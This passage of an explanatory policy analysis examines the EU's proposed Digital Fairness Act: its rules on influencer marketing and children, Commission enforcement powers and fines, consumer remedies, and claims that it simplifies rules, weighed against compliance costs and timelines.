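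In a joint letter on 6 July, fifteen advocacy groups asked for a law that would force platforms to label influencer marketing clearly, according to MLex's *EU online commerce law must force clear labeling of influencer marketing* (2026). Article 11 instead relies on influencers to declare it. That makes sense because a platform usually can't know that a manufacturer paid Nora, but it could still ask her whenever a video contains a discount code.

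### Children in the audience and on the screen

Article 11(3) would prohibit influencers from directly urging minors to buy something or to pester their parents for it. "Get your mum to order this lunchbox" would be unlawful, while "my lunchbox comes out on Friday" probably would not. The UCPD's blacklist already imposes much the same ban on all traders.

Influencers also could not present a product as suitable for minors when it isn't, for example by including an anti-wrinkle cream in a skincare routine for 12-year-olds. The article would prohibit hiding the commercial purpose of content from minors, "in particular" where minors make the content or appear in it. An example is an eight-year-old's toy "review" that doesn't disclose that the manufacturer paid the child's parents.

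These rules would affect a lot of shopping. According to FiscalNote, a policy-information company, Euroconsumers found that 80% of minors follow influencers and that seven in ten teenagers have bought something because an influencer promoted it. The second figure is a rough estimate at best, because it relies on teenagers knowing why they bought something.

Article 11 would protect children who watch influencers more than children who work as influencers. Net Influencer, a trade publication, quotes a 2025 study that calls influencing by children "a new form of child labour", with risks to their privacy and mental health. In November 2025 Parliament asked for a ban on platforms paying for content by child influencers. Since 2020, France has required parents to set aside some of a child influencer's earnings until the child grows up. Such protections fit more naturally in labour or family law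 than in a law about selling.

### What must the brand do?

Sibony and colleagues write that Article 11(6) would require a brand that uses an influencer to ensure, "contractually, or by other appropriate means", that the influencer complies. Before the proposal appeared, Inside Privacy noted that consumer authorities had begun to bring cases against companies whose products influencers promote.

It is unclear how much a brand must do beyond writing a clause into the contract. "Ensure" suggests the brand is responsible for the result, but "appropriate means" suggests a reasonable effort is enough. If the clause alone were sufficient, the rice-cooker company could require a label, see that Nora's video had none and let it run. A sensible minimum would be for the company to check the posts it pays for and withhold the fee until they are labelled.

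That is easy for a brand with ten influencers but harder for a shop with 5,000 affiliates, who post links and earn a commission on each sale. The shop could check a random sample and look more closely at those who sell the most. Unrequested gifts come with no contract, so the blender company would need to put a note about labelling in the parcel.

### How much influencer advertising is hidden?

In February 2024 the Commission and national authorities published the results of an inspection of 576 influencers. Of these, 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising. About 38% did not use the platforms' labels. About 40% promoted their own products or brands, and most of that group did not consistently disclose that they were doing so. The doubt about Nora's chilli oil could therefore affect many people.

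The 20% figure counts only influencers who disclose their advertising systematically. It excludes someone who labels nine posts out of ten, so the share of advertising that goes undisclosed may be lower than 80%. The authorities also chose whom to inspect, so their sample may not be representative. Other evidence suggests that the problem is at least as serious, however. For *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts about a range of brands and estimated that 96% of the sponsored ones had no disclosure, though they had to infer which unlabelled posts were sponsored.

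FiscalNote argues that more consistent enforcement could improve trust without "unnecessary new rules". Three retail associations, Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe, made a similar point about the whole package the day after the Commission published it. These figures partly support this argument, since hiding a paid promotion was illegal throughout. But fixed wording and a compulsory tool would make enforcement much easier, because officials would no longer have to debate whether "thanks to my friends at RiceCo" was clear enough.

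### Do people notice the labels?

People often overlook advertising labels, and the wording affects how well they work. For *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 adults an advertisement in the style of a news article, and only 17 recognised it as an advertisement. Labels with the words "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than vaguer phrases such as "brand voice". In *Disclosing Instagram Influencer Advertising* (2017), Evans and colleagues tested labels on influencer posts with 237 students, and "Paid ad" made them more likely to recognise the advertising.

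Neither experiment tested "commercial collaboration", but it seems closer to the vague phrases. Influencers will probably prefer it because it sounds more like a joint project than a payment. The legislature should test both terms on consumers and drop "commercial collaboration" if fewer people understand it.

When people do notice a label, they tend to become more sceptical. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020), by Martin Eisend and colleagues, combined dozens of experiments. It found that disclosure helps people recognise advertising and lowers their opinion of the brand and the person promoting it. This helps to explain why influencers leave labels out.

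The results are less encouraging for children. In *Effects of Disclosing Influencer Marketing in Videos* (2020), Eva van Reijmersdal and colleagues tracked young adolescents' eye movements and found that they paid more attention to a label shown before the video than to one that appeared as it started. Article 11 requires labels to be prominent, but their timing may matter just as much.

Children who see an advertising label may still want the product. In a 2019 experiment, Anna Coates and colleagues showed 151 children aged 9 to 11 a video in which a YouTuber promoted either a snack or a non-food product. Those who saw the snack video with an advertising label then ate 41% more of the snack than those who saw the non-food video. The label didn't protect them, and the researchers suspected that it had even strengthened the effect, perhaps by drawing attention to the snack. One small experiment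 can't settle whether it did, but the result suggests that for young children, limits on what influencers may promote, and how, matter more than labels.

### Could influencers keep their home address private?

When an advertisement gives a product's features and price, the UCPD can require the trader to state a geographical address. Many influencers work from home, so this could help a stalker find where they live. Article 7(4) of the DFA would lift the requirement for traders who don't sell directly to consumers, including influencers.

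Nora would benefit when she promotes the rice cooker, because its buyers can turn to the manufacturer or the shop. She would still have to give an address when she sells chilli oil herself, which is fair, because customers need somewhere to send complaints. Most influencers should qualify, since earning a commission on someone else's product doesn't make them the seller. Buy buttons on social media were also not yet widespread in Europe in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Digital Fairness Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 4* (2025).

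The EU's E-Commerce Directive separately requires online service providers to publish a geographical address, and an influencer with a business account can fall under that rule. Unless the legislature changes it too, Nora might still have to put her address on her profile.

### What would happen to the French influencer law?

France adopted the best-known national law on influencers in June 2023. Its definition of an influencer, like the DFA's, depends on a person using their fame among their audience in return for something. The law also introduced the French equivalents of the DFA's two labels. After the Commission objected that parts of the law conflicted with EU rules, France amended it in 2024, and influencers may now use equivalent wording instead. The DFA would make the two labels compulsory again, across the EU.

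| Subject | French law | Article 11 of the DFA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered images | Label for retouched or computer-generated faces and bodies in promotions | No such label |
| Cosmetic surgery | Ban on promotion | Ban only where other law already prohibits advertising it |
| Risky financial products | Bans or strict limits on promotion | Ban only where other law already prohibits advertising them |
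| Contracts | In writing above a set value | Brand must ensure compliance, by contract or other means |

Under the published proposal, which refers to other laws on this point, influencers could not market products that nobody may lawfully advertise, such as cigarettes, or products that are dangerous under EU safety law, such as a toaster that gives electric shocks. This is narrower than what seemed likely in July 2026, when McNally (2026), in *Influencers will be curbed under Michael McGrath's new EU Digital Fairness Act*, expected the DFA to restrict the promotion of plastic surgery, gambling and risky financial products. A clinic could still pay an influencer to promote its nose operations wherever such advertising is legal.

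The DFA would be a maximum-harmonisation law like the UCPD, so France could not keep different labelling rules in the area the DFA covers. It could probably keep some of its other rules. The UCPD allows national rules on the health and safety aspects of products, and the surgery ban could survive if the DFA keeps that exception. France could probably also keep its rules on promoting financial services, because the exception for them would stay, and on contracts between brands and influencers, because those contracts do not involve consumers. The label for retouched images is most at risk. France could defend it as a health measure because such images may harm young people's view of their bodies, but a brand could reply that the label is a rule about misleading advertising, which the DFA already covers.

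Spain's rules for large influencers are safer because they belong to audiovisual law. They apply to people who earn at least €300,000 a year from their videos, publish at least 24 videos a year, and have at least one million followers on one platform or two million in total. Nora has too few followers to be covered, but the DFA would apply to her from her first paid video.

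## Who would enforce the rules, and with what penalties?

National authorities enforce EU consumer law today. If an online shop in Lyon advertises fake discounts, the French consumer authority investigates it under French law. This works less well against a company that does the same in 27 countries, and the Commission wants to handle some of those cases itself. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes that the Commission can currently only help national authorities coordinate. The DFA would set out what traders must do, and the new CPC Regulation would govern most of the enforcement procedure.

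### Two years of talks with Temu

The current CPC Regulation has applied since January 2020. A joint action under it usually goes as follows:

1. A national authority or an approved consumer organisation alerts the others to a suspected infringement in several countries.
2. The authorities investigate, with one or more of them in the lead. The Commission coordinates the largest cases.
3. They send the company a list of the practices they consider illegal, usually with a month to reply.
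4. The company offers commitments to change. If these are inadequate, each authority can take measures under its own law, including fines.

Most actions end in commitments. In November 2024 the authorities notified the Chinese marketplace Temu of practices including fake discounts, fake reviews and pressure selling. They accepted its commitments on 26 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). The action did not lead to a fine, but Temu promised to drop its "almost sold out" messages, to stop making people spin a wheel before entering the shop, and to distinguish real discounts from comparisons with a reference price.

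Two years is a long time, though this was the broadest joint action so far and Temu changed many features during the talks. The bigger problem is that companies can profit from delay. BEUC's *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) warns that they may use commitments to stall. For example, if false stock warnings earned a company an extra €50 million a year, it would keep €100 million by negotiating for two years before promising to stop.

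National authorities can be tougher when they act alone. The network notified Shein, another Chinese retailer, of suspected breaches in May 2025. In July, after a separate investigation, France fined the company €40 million over false discounts and unsupported environmental claims. Other countries' laws allow much smaller fines. Italy, for example, caps fines for unfair commercial practices at €10 million, according to Euroconsumers' *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026). The cap doesn't apply in joint actions, for which EU law already requires higher maximum fines.

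Temu also allows a rough comparison with how the Commission acts when it has its own powers. The Commission opened a case against Temu under the DSA on 31 October 2024, about a week before the consumer authorities' notification. Soares (2026) reports in *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* that it fined the company €200 million roughly 19 months later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. This is better evidence that the Commission is willing to fine than that it is faster, which it supports only weakly because the two cases dealt with different conduct and the consumer authorities had far more practices to examine.

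After the fine, the Commission preliminarily found on 17 November 2026 that Temu's measures against illegal goods were inadequate. For example, Temu asked sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026).

### Which cases could the Commission take?

Article 30(4) of the DFA would let the Commission investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension", as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. Under the current CPC Regulation, that term means a practice likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states (18 countries), which together have at least two thirds of the EU's population (about 300 million people).

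If the new regulation keeps this definition, some very large cases will stay with national authorities. A shop that cheats people only in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland can reach about two thirds of the EU's population, but the definition requires 18 countries. A lower country threshold would make sense when so many people are affected.

In its highlights, which EUbusiness reproduces, the Commission promises direct powers to investigate and fine but doesn't describe the stages of an investigation. The obvious model is the DSA, under which the Commission opens proceedings, demands documents and data, and sends the company preliminary findings. The company can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and it can challenge a fine in the EU courts.

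In April 2026, a senior Commission official also asked for the power to suspend platforms (Newman, 2026, *EU regulators seek more powers to enforce consumer protection laws*). EuroCommerce's *Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026) likewise called for an EU instrument to temporarily suspend a company's market access. The highlights mention only fines. As a last resort, national authorities can already arrange for access to a website to be restricted if the site threatens serious harm to consumers.

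National authorities would get "timelines for key steps", but the highlights don't include the actual time limits. The current regulation normally gives an authority 30 days to answer another authority's request for information and six months to stop an infringement at another's request. It sets no final deadline for a joint action. A deadline for accepting or rejecting a company's commitments would therefore be the most useful addition, since that stage took up the two years in the Temu case.

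#### A representative for companies outside the EU

According to EUbusiness, companies based outside the EU would need a legal representative inside it to deal with national authorities and the Commission. At present, a national authority may have nobody to send its questions to when it investigates an online shop whose only premises are a warehouse in Shenzhen.

The rule would help most with companies that want to keep selling in Europe. A fraudulent shop won't appoint a representative, and Euroconsumers points out that such traders may have disappeared by the time an authority reaches a decision. Against such traders, blocking the website quickly matters more than having an address to write to. It also matters whether the representative would be liable for the company's breaches. The DSA allows authorities to hold representatives liable, which gives representatives a reason to choose their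 clients carefully.

### Why does the Commission need a regulation?

The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly to traders, which is why recital 5 of the DFA links the change of legal form to enforcement. If the UCPD stayed a directive, the Commission would have to apply up to 27 national laws in one case. This is conceivable, since the European Central Bank applies national laws that implement directives when it supervises large banks, but companies could then argue about 27 sets of wording.

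The same reasoning limits what the Commission could do with its new powers. The Consumer Rights Directive and the Price Indication Directive would remain directives. If the Commission brought a case like Temu's under the new system, it could probably take only part of it:

| Practice | Main law | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake reviews and false "almost sold out" messages | DFA | Commission or national authorities |
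| A misleading comparison with a reference price | DFA | Commission or national authorities |
| A discount that ignores the lowest price of the past 30 days | Price Indication Directive | National authorities |
| No clear "order and pay" button | Consumer Rights Directive | National authorities |
| Late refunds after a withdrawal | Consumer Rights Directive | National authorities |

The Commission could try to treat some of the last three as misleading practices under the DFA, but a late refund doesn't fit that description well. A company might then face the Commission and a group of national authorities over the same checkout page. Parliament and the Council could reduce this problem by moving the most important online duties from the Consumer Rights Directive into a regulation.

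The European Commission may also be planning to enforce laws outside the DFA. The DFA's explanatory memorandum cites the CPC proposal, whose full title lists amendments to regulations on passengers' rights and on geo-blocking (refusing customers because of where they live). Those regulations already apply directly.

### How large could a fine be?

Press coverage usually links the 6% ceiling on fines to the CPC proposal, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that Article 35(6) of the DFA also contains it.

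| | Commission | National authorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turnover that counts | €50 billion worldwide | €10 billion in the countries concerned |
| Maximum rate | 6% | 4%, if national law sets the lowest maximum allowed |
| Highest possible fine | €3 billion | €400 million |

The Commission's maximum is seven and a half times the national one. Most of the difference comes from counting worldwide turnover, since 6% of €10 billion would be €600 million. For a retailer that sells only in the countries concerned, the Commission's maximum would be one and a half times the national one.

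Each member state must set its maximum fine for joint actions at 4% or more. Poland's consumer authority, for example, can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover.

If no turnover figures are available, the national maximum must be at least €2 million. That is a sensible fallback for a small foreign shop without published accounts, but the company in the example could use it to cut its maximum fine from €400 million to €2 million by withholding its figures. Authorities should be able to estimate a company's turnover when it refuses to cooperate.

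Actual fines tend to be far below the ceiling. The DSA also allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, but Temu's €200 million fine was about 0.4% of its parent company PDD's 2024 turnover of about €50 billion. BEUC argues that powerful companies often accept fines as a cost of doing business. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the profit from the practice. If a practice earns €200 million and authorities catch one offender in four, the fine has to be above €800 million. The 6% ceiling would permit that for a company of PDD's size, but the 4% national ceiling might not, because it is based only on turnover in the member states concerned.

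### What could a cheated customer claim?

Fines go to public budgets, so they don't compensate victims. Since May 2022, the UCPD has given people harmed by an unfair practice a right to compensation and, where relevant, to a price reduction or an end to the contract. The DFA would carry over the directive's substance and make any breach of the new rules in Chapter III unfair in itself, so the same remedies should be available for those breaches.

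If the cooking service charged Inês, the subscriber from the earlier example, €96 after her free trial without asking, she would only have to show that it took the money without her acceptance. But a company can count on few people suing over €96.

Collective actions are meant to solve this. Under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people for refunds or compensation. If the service charged 300,000 people in this way, the claim would be worth €28.8 million. The directive covers breaches of the UCPD. References to the UCPD would become references to the DFA, so the directive should automatically cover the new rules too.

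How well this works would still depend on where Inês lives. A Dutch court can include all affected residents unless they opt out, but people in Germany have to register. Most people won't register for €96, so the same breach could cost a company much more in one country than in another. The DFA would make the rules on unfair practices uniform but leave these differences in collective actions in place.

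Public enforcement could do more for victims. The European Consumer Centre in Spain (2026) reports that the centres want authorities to link their actions to refunds and compensation. Temu's main commitments include refunds within 14 days for people who return goods, but no payment to people who had already bought something because of a fake discount. The current CPC Regulation already lets authorities obtain such payments if the company agrees.

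Commitments can also make private claims harder, because there may be no formal decision that the company broke the law. In competition law, national courts can't contradict the Commission's finding that a cartel was illegal, so victims only have to prove their losses. A similar rule for the Commission's consumer decisions would make claims like Inês's much cheaper to bring.

#### Who has to prove what?

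Under the UCPD, courts and authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim. If a shop says only two pairs of shoes are left, it may have to produce its stock records. This power doesn't help when there is no claim to check, such as when an app seems to raise prices for people it classifies as desperate.

Participants at a European Commission event on the review of consumer law discussed the burden of proof, and both BEUC and the academics behind "digital asymmetry" want to shift more of it to companies. The Commission's highlights don't mention a general reversal, which would make companies prove their innocence. The DFA would mostly help by reducing what a claimant has to prove. That is enough for a missing cancellation button, which anyone can photograph, but not for a claim under Article 13, on personalised prices, which would require evidence of what the trader knew.

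Consumer organisations could fill part of the gap by gathering evidence from many people. Euroconsumers complains that when these organisations submit an alert, authorities don't have to keep them informed. According to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), the new CPC Regulation would involve consumer organisations more.

### Could a company be punished twice?

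Consumer authorities, data-protection authorities and the Commission could all take action against the same large platform. Two cases can proceed at the same time without punishing the same conduct, as with Temu, where one concerns fake discounts and the other unsafe toys.

Other cases would overlap more. For example, an online pharmacy that used orders for sleeping pills to target advertisements without its customers' consent could breach both Article 12 of the DFA and the GDPR. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fines under the two laws add up to €5 billion.

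The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and an offence counts as the same if the facts are the same, even when the authorities apply different laws. But in a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may each impose a fine for the same facts if the law makes this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the total is proportionate.

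The Court applied this to consumer law a year later. Italy had fined Volkswagen €5 million under its version of the UCPD for misleading buyers about diesel emissions. German prosecutors then imposed a €1 billion penalty, which became final first. The Court held that the Italian fine could not stand if both covered the same facts, unless the conditions for an exception were met, and it saw no sign that the authorities had coordinated. By the same reasoning, a small fine that becomes final first could protect a company from a much larger one for the same facts.

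The DSA would take precedence over the DFA where the two overlap, which would prevent some of these conflicts. The CPC Regulation should also settle conflicts between the Commission and national authorities. In competition law, national authorities lose the power to act on a case once the Commission opens proceedings, and the same rule would work here.

Too little enforcement is at least as likely as too much, because each authority may assume that another will act. BEUC wants consumer, data-protection and competition authorities to work together more closely, and EuroCommerce has asked for something similar on behalf of retailers. For the pharmacy, the simplest solution would be a single investigation whose evidence both authorities could use.

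### Does the Commission have the staff and the independence?

Euroconsumers says many national authorities lack the IT and AI skills to detect new kinds of infringement. DIGITALEUROPE also argues that these authorities need more money, technology and staff, but it proposes this instead of the DFA. Central enforcement could help, because one team of engineers at the Commission can examine an app's code or its records of price tests for all 27 countries.

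The Commission would need to hire that team. Under the DSA, the largest platforms pay an annual fee that covers the cost of supervising them. The highlights include no such fee for consumer law, so the money may have to come from the EU budget. Even with a good budget, the Commission would probably take only a handful of cases a year, and the rest would stay with authorities that are currently short of staff.

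The Commission is also a political body that negotiates trade agreements as well as enforcing the law. In September 2025 it delayed a €2.95 billion competition fine against Google for several days after its trade commissioner reportedly objected, though it eventually imposed the fine. National enforcers aren't always more independent. France's consumer authority, for example, is part of the economy ministry. Courts can annul an unjustified fine, but they can do little about a case that the Commission never opens. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for declining a case would make political favours harder to hide.

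#### Pressure from Washington

The United States has already retaliated over the DSA. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its blue tick misled users about who was behind an account. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, and four others from entering the country, and its trade representative threatened measures against European service companies.

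Consumer cases should be easier to defend, because it is hard to present a fake discount or a hidden cancellation button as free speech. It also helps that Temu and Shein are Chinese. But many of the biggest app stores, games and subscription services are American, and a fine based on worldwide turnover would be calculated partly on their US sales. The US government could call that discriminatory even if the Commission treated every company alike.

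#### Will national governments give up their cases?

*EU mulls change in key consumer protection law to strengthen enforcement* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was already considering direct enforcement in April 2026, so governments have had some warning. Before the proposal appeared, the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority asked in its *Public consultation* response that new forms of cooperation not undermine national enforcement priorities. Countries with active authorities have the most to lose, since they would give up control over their best-known cases and the income from fines.

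Smaller countries may welcome the change, because their authorities can't easily take on a company with more lawyers than they have staff. In Council of the EU papers from early 2026, a delegation also proposed wording about gaps "with regard to enforcement". Businesses may resist less than usual. EuroCommerce supports a stronger mandate for the Commission in certain EU-wide cases, and the three retail associations that criticised the DFA accept a larger role for the Commission if its powers are "clearly defined and proportionate".

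National governments would have good reason to insist on a deadline for the Commission to decide whether to take a case. Otherwise a Belgian authority might spend a year preparing an action against a marketplace and then have the Commission take it over, or wait a year for the Commission to act and then learn that it does not intend to.

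## Does the act simplify EU rules or add to them?

The package would simplify some EU rules, but it would add more than it removes. The Commission has always presented it as partly a simplification. After a parliamentary hearing in January 2026, Electron Libre noted that the act officially had two aims, stronger consumer protection and simpler rules for business. In June, McGrath told a Dublin conference that it belonged to "an ambitious agenda of simplification and modernisation", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026).

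### What did the Commission promise?

Von der Leyen's second Commission, which took office in December 2024, promised to cut companies' recurring administrative costs by 25% before its term ends in 2029, and those of small and medium-sized firms by 35%. It estimated the total saving at €37.5 billion a year. Administrative costs are what companies spend on reports, records, labels and information for customers. The target does not cover "adjustment costs", the costs of changing a product or the way a company works.

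This distinction favours the DFA. If a video service spends €300,000 building an off switch for autoplay, the target is unaffected, but if it saves €5,000 a year because it no longer has to repeat information to customers, the saving counts towards the target. The Commission could therefore meet its target while companies' total costs went up.

The main simplification proposal for technology companies is the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, a pair of bills that would amend many existing laws. One would merge several data laws, relax some GDPR duties (such as reporting minor breaches), and make it easier to train AI on personal data. It would also require websites to let people refuse cookies with one click and bar them from asking again for six months. The other bill would postpone the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026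 to December 2027 or later. The Commission expected the omnibus to save up to €5 billion by 2029.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI bill in May 2026, while the more contested data bill was still going through both institutions that summer. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the simplification drive too slow and digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The Council of the EU's October overview, *Simplification of EU rules* (2026), describes the EU as "on track" to simplify legislation in several areas.

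The Commission announced the omnibus on the same day as the Consumer Agenda that promised the DFA. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) pointed out the tension between the two at the time, although it favoured a strong act. A government can remove pointless paperwork and still ban fake countdown timers, but the Commission has to show that the DFA's own simplifications are worthwhile.

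### What would companies save?

The savings come partly from the DFA and partly from the simplification directive, COM(2026) 1110, which would amend the Consumer Rights Directive and the ePrivacy Directive.

| Change | Who would benefit | What they would save |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One regulation instead of 27 national laws | Traders that sell in several countries | Checking each country's version of the same rules |
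| Lighter information duties for repeat in-app purchases | Games and other apps | Giving the same customer the same details every time |
| Clearer rules on withdrawing from media subscriptions | Streaming services and publishers | Disputes over whether they sell "content" or a "service" |
| No separate rule on dark patterns in financial services | Banks and insurers that sell online | Following a special rule alongside the general one |
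| No address in some advertisements | Influencers and others who don't sell directly | Publishing a home or office address |

The first change is smaller than it sounds. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the official reasoning is that one act would replace 27 national transpositions and reduce "gold-plating", where national governments add their own requirements to EU rules. But the UCPD already forbids most gold-plating, so companies' savings would come mainly from fewer differences in wording and interpretation. A shop that sells only in its own country would save nothing and would have to learn a new text. In the Commission's 2022 digital economy index, 18% of small and medium-sized firms sold online and only 9% sold online to other EU countries.

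An EU regulation also wouldn't fully replace the 27 sets of national laws. Germany's unfair competition act protects competitors as well as consumers, so Germany would probably have to keep part of it. A German retailer might then have to consult both the EU regulation and the national statute instead of one law.

National rules differ more on price reductions. Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive, which makes shops show the lowest price of the past 30 days, lets governments set different rules for perishable goods, new products and discounts that grow in steps. Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe complain that the differing rules fragment the single market and that the proposal does nothing about them. They have a good point, because a retailer running one sale in ten countries would gain more from a uniform discount rule than from a new legal form for rules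 that are already nearly uniform.

The exemption for in-app purchases is easier to defend. Someone who buys the same pack of coins five times in an evening learns nothing from the fifth copy of the seller's details. The price should still appear every time, since it can change and is what the player most needs to know. Even with this exemption, a game company would have a new duty under Chapter III to show what each item costs in euros.

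The Digital Omnibus would also change the ePrivacy Directive's cookie rules, so Parliament and the Council will have to keep two sets of amendments to one short directive consistent. The Commission's promise to keep consumer protection intact limits how much the simplification measures can save, because most of the Consumer Rights Directive's requirements for traders exist to protect consumers.

### How many new duties would a company have?

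The count of "nearly twenty" new obligations is a poor guide to the burden on any one company. Counting each duty separately would give a higher number, since Article 11 alone contains several for influencers and another for brands, but no ordinary trader would have to follow all of them.

| Trader | New rules most likely to matter |
| --- | --- |
| Carpet shop without a website | Hardly any |
| Potter who sells mugs on her own website | Manipulative design, human contact |
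| Large online fashion shop | The same, plus personalised advertising and prices, paid influencers and price comparisons |
| Subscription language app | Manipulative design, human contact, off switches, free trials, renewals and cancellation |
| Free game popular with teenagers | Manipulative design, human contact, off switches, virtual currency, loot boxes and pay-to-win |

SMEunited, which represents crafts and small firms, says that a craftsperson with a web shop can't be expected to navigate several overlapping regimes. It calls the simplification measures "quite insignificant" compared with the new requirements. A potter who runs an honest website and answers her own emails would have almost nothing to change. But she would still have to find that out, and a lawyer might charge several hundred euros for the advice.

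SMEunited wants legislators to concentrate new duties on the platforms and business models that pose the risks. The DFA already does this to a large extent, because duties such as disclosing loot boxes don't apply to a potter selling online. A general exemption for small firms would go too far, since a fake countdown timer is just as deceptive on a small website. A short official guide for shops that use neither subscriptions nor profiling would remove most of the potter's burden and cost very little.

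### What would compliance cost?

The impact assessment's estimated consumer gain of €13.7 billion a year has received much more attention than any estimate of what companies would pay. In April 2025, McGrath acknowledged that EU consumer law costs businesses millions of euros a year, according to Euronews, and said the new law would reduce the administrative burden, particularly for smaller firms. CCIA Europe, SMEunited and the three retail associations complained about compliance costs when the proposal appeared, but none gave a total in its statement.

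A rough calculation can show how high the costs would have to be to outweigh the benefits. It uses invented inputs for a market of one million online traders.

| Firms | Number | One-off cost for each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 950,000 | €1,000 | €0.95 billion |
| Medium-sized | 49,000 | €20,000 | €0.98 billion |
| Large | 1,000 | €1 million | €1 billion |

The one-off cost would be about €2.9 billion. If companies spent a fifth of that each year on checks, updates and staff, the recurring cost would be about €0.6 billion. Even if the benefits were only a fifth of the Commission's estimate, or €2.7 billion a year, they would cover the recurring cost and pay back the one-off cost in less than a year and a half.

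The result would change if companies' costs were ten times higher, as they could conceivably be. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre sceptical of regulation, points to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The Commission expected it to cost all the companies concerned a total of about €21 million to €28 million. Amazon later said that its costs were "multiple orders of magnitude" above the prediction. Divided among six companies, the prediction is roughly €4 million each, and two orders of magnitude more would be €400 million. Amazon has an interest in a high number, and outsiders can't easily check it. Still, the example is a good reason not to rely on an official cost estimate that has no margin for error.

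Both the cost and the benefit estimates are incomplete. Compliance costs normally leave out the revenue a company loses when customers stop paying for things they didn't want, and the time managers spend on the new rules instead of on their business. The benefit estimate covers only consumers, so it misses what honest traders gain when rivals can no longer lie about stock. The Commission's figures are also hard to reconcile. On the day of the proposal, McGrath put consumers' annual losses from such sales tactics at about €10.3 billion, according to ZDFheute, the news site of the German broadcaster ZDF. That is less than the €13.7 billion the measures would supposedly prevent, perhaps because the larger figure includes lost time.

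Averages also don't show how the costs affect businesses of different sizes. The potter's €1,000 would be a month's profit in a bad year, while a large fashion shop could lose €1 million without changing its prices enough for customers to notice.

### Are 12 months enough?

Article 40 would give traders 12 months to comply after the act enters into force. The GDPR gave them two years, and the DSA gave most platforms 15 months. Traders had about 30 months to prepare for the withdrawal button that became compulsory in June 2026, although governments needed much of that time to write national laws. Traders might reasonably ask for more than 12 months under the new act, because redesigning a website takes more work than adding a button.

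A subscription language app with versions for iPhone, Android and the web would have to do roughly the following:

1. Go through every screen, email and notification and list those that the act affects.
2. Decide how each new feature should work. For example, if someone turns off streaks for a month and then turns them on again, does the old streak come back?
3. Design the new screens and test whether people can find the switches.
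4. Build all three versions and store each user's choices so that an update doesn't erase them.
5. Translate the new text and have lawyers check it in each language.
6. Release the changes, and make people with old versions of the app update it.

A competent team could do this for one feature in a few months. The language app would have to do it for streaks, notifications, free trials, renewals and cancellation, and arrange for staff to answer customers. A large company can split these tasks among teams, but a company with four engineers would spend nearly all of that year on them.

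Companies would have some warning, because negotiators usually settle the text months before a law enters into force. They can also remove already illegal practices now. But few will build a switch for a feature while Parliament and the Council are still debating whether it should be off by default. If the KIDS Act followed a year later with different definitions, the same app might need a second redesign.

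The AI Act set a date for its high-risk rules before the technical standards existed, and the EU then had to postpone that date through the Digital Omnibus. To avoid repeating this, legislators could apply the blacklist after 12 months and give companies 24 months to comply with the rules on switches, buttons and customer service. They should also avoid a deadline in November or December, when many online shops stop changing their checkout pages so that nothing breaks during the Christmas season.

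### Which objections could amendments meet?

Some business complaints are about particular rules. Alexandre Roure of CCIA Europe, quoted by Peters, warns that the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication, check a security warning or review privacy settings. A one-line exception for security would protect the first two. Privacy reminders need more care, because a company can use them to push people towards sharing more data. The omnibus's six-month limit on repeated cookie requests would be a sensible model for them.

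CCIA Europe also objects that the wider definition of vulnerable consumers could force companies to monitor users for signs of addiction or money trouble, contrary to the GDPR's principle of collecting as little data as possible. It criticises the wording that traders should "reasonably" foresee such vulnerabilities. Almost the same words have been in the UCPD since 2005 without leading to general monitoring. But the new list of circumstances is broader, and only some of the DFA's articles state that traders need not process extra data. Repeating that assurance in Article 5 would answer most of the complaint.

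The three retail associations call the proposed approach to price comparisons "highly restrictive" and say it undermines widespread, legitimate business models. A good rule would still let traders compare their prices with those other shops actually charge, provided they have evidence. MLex's *EU’s digital fairness law could disproportionately hit media, trade groups say* (2026) reports that media and creative-sector groups asked in April for the act to target services that pose a real risk and spare low-risk media businesses. That is reasonable for addictive design but less so for subscriptions, because newspapers can trap subscribers as easily as other businesses can.

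### Who objects to any new law?

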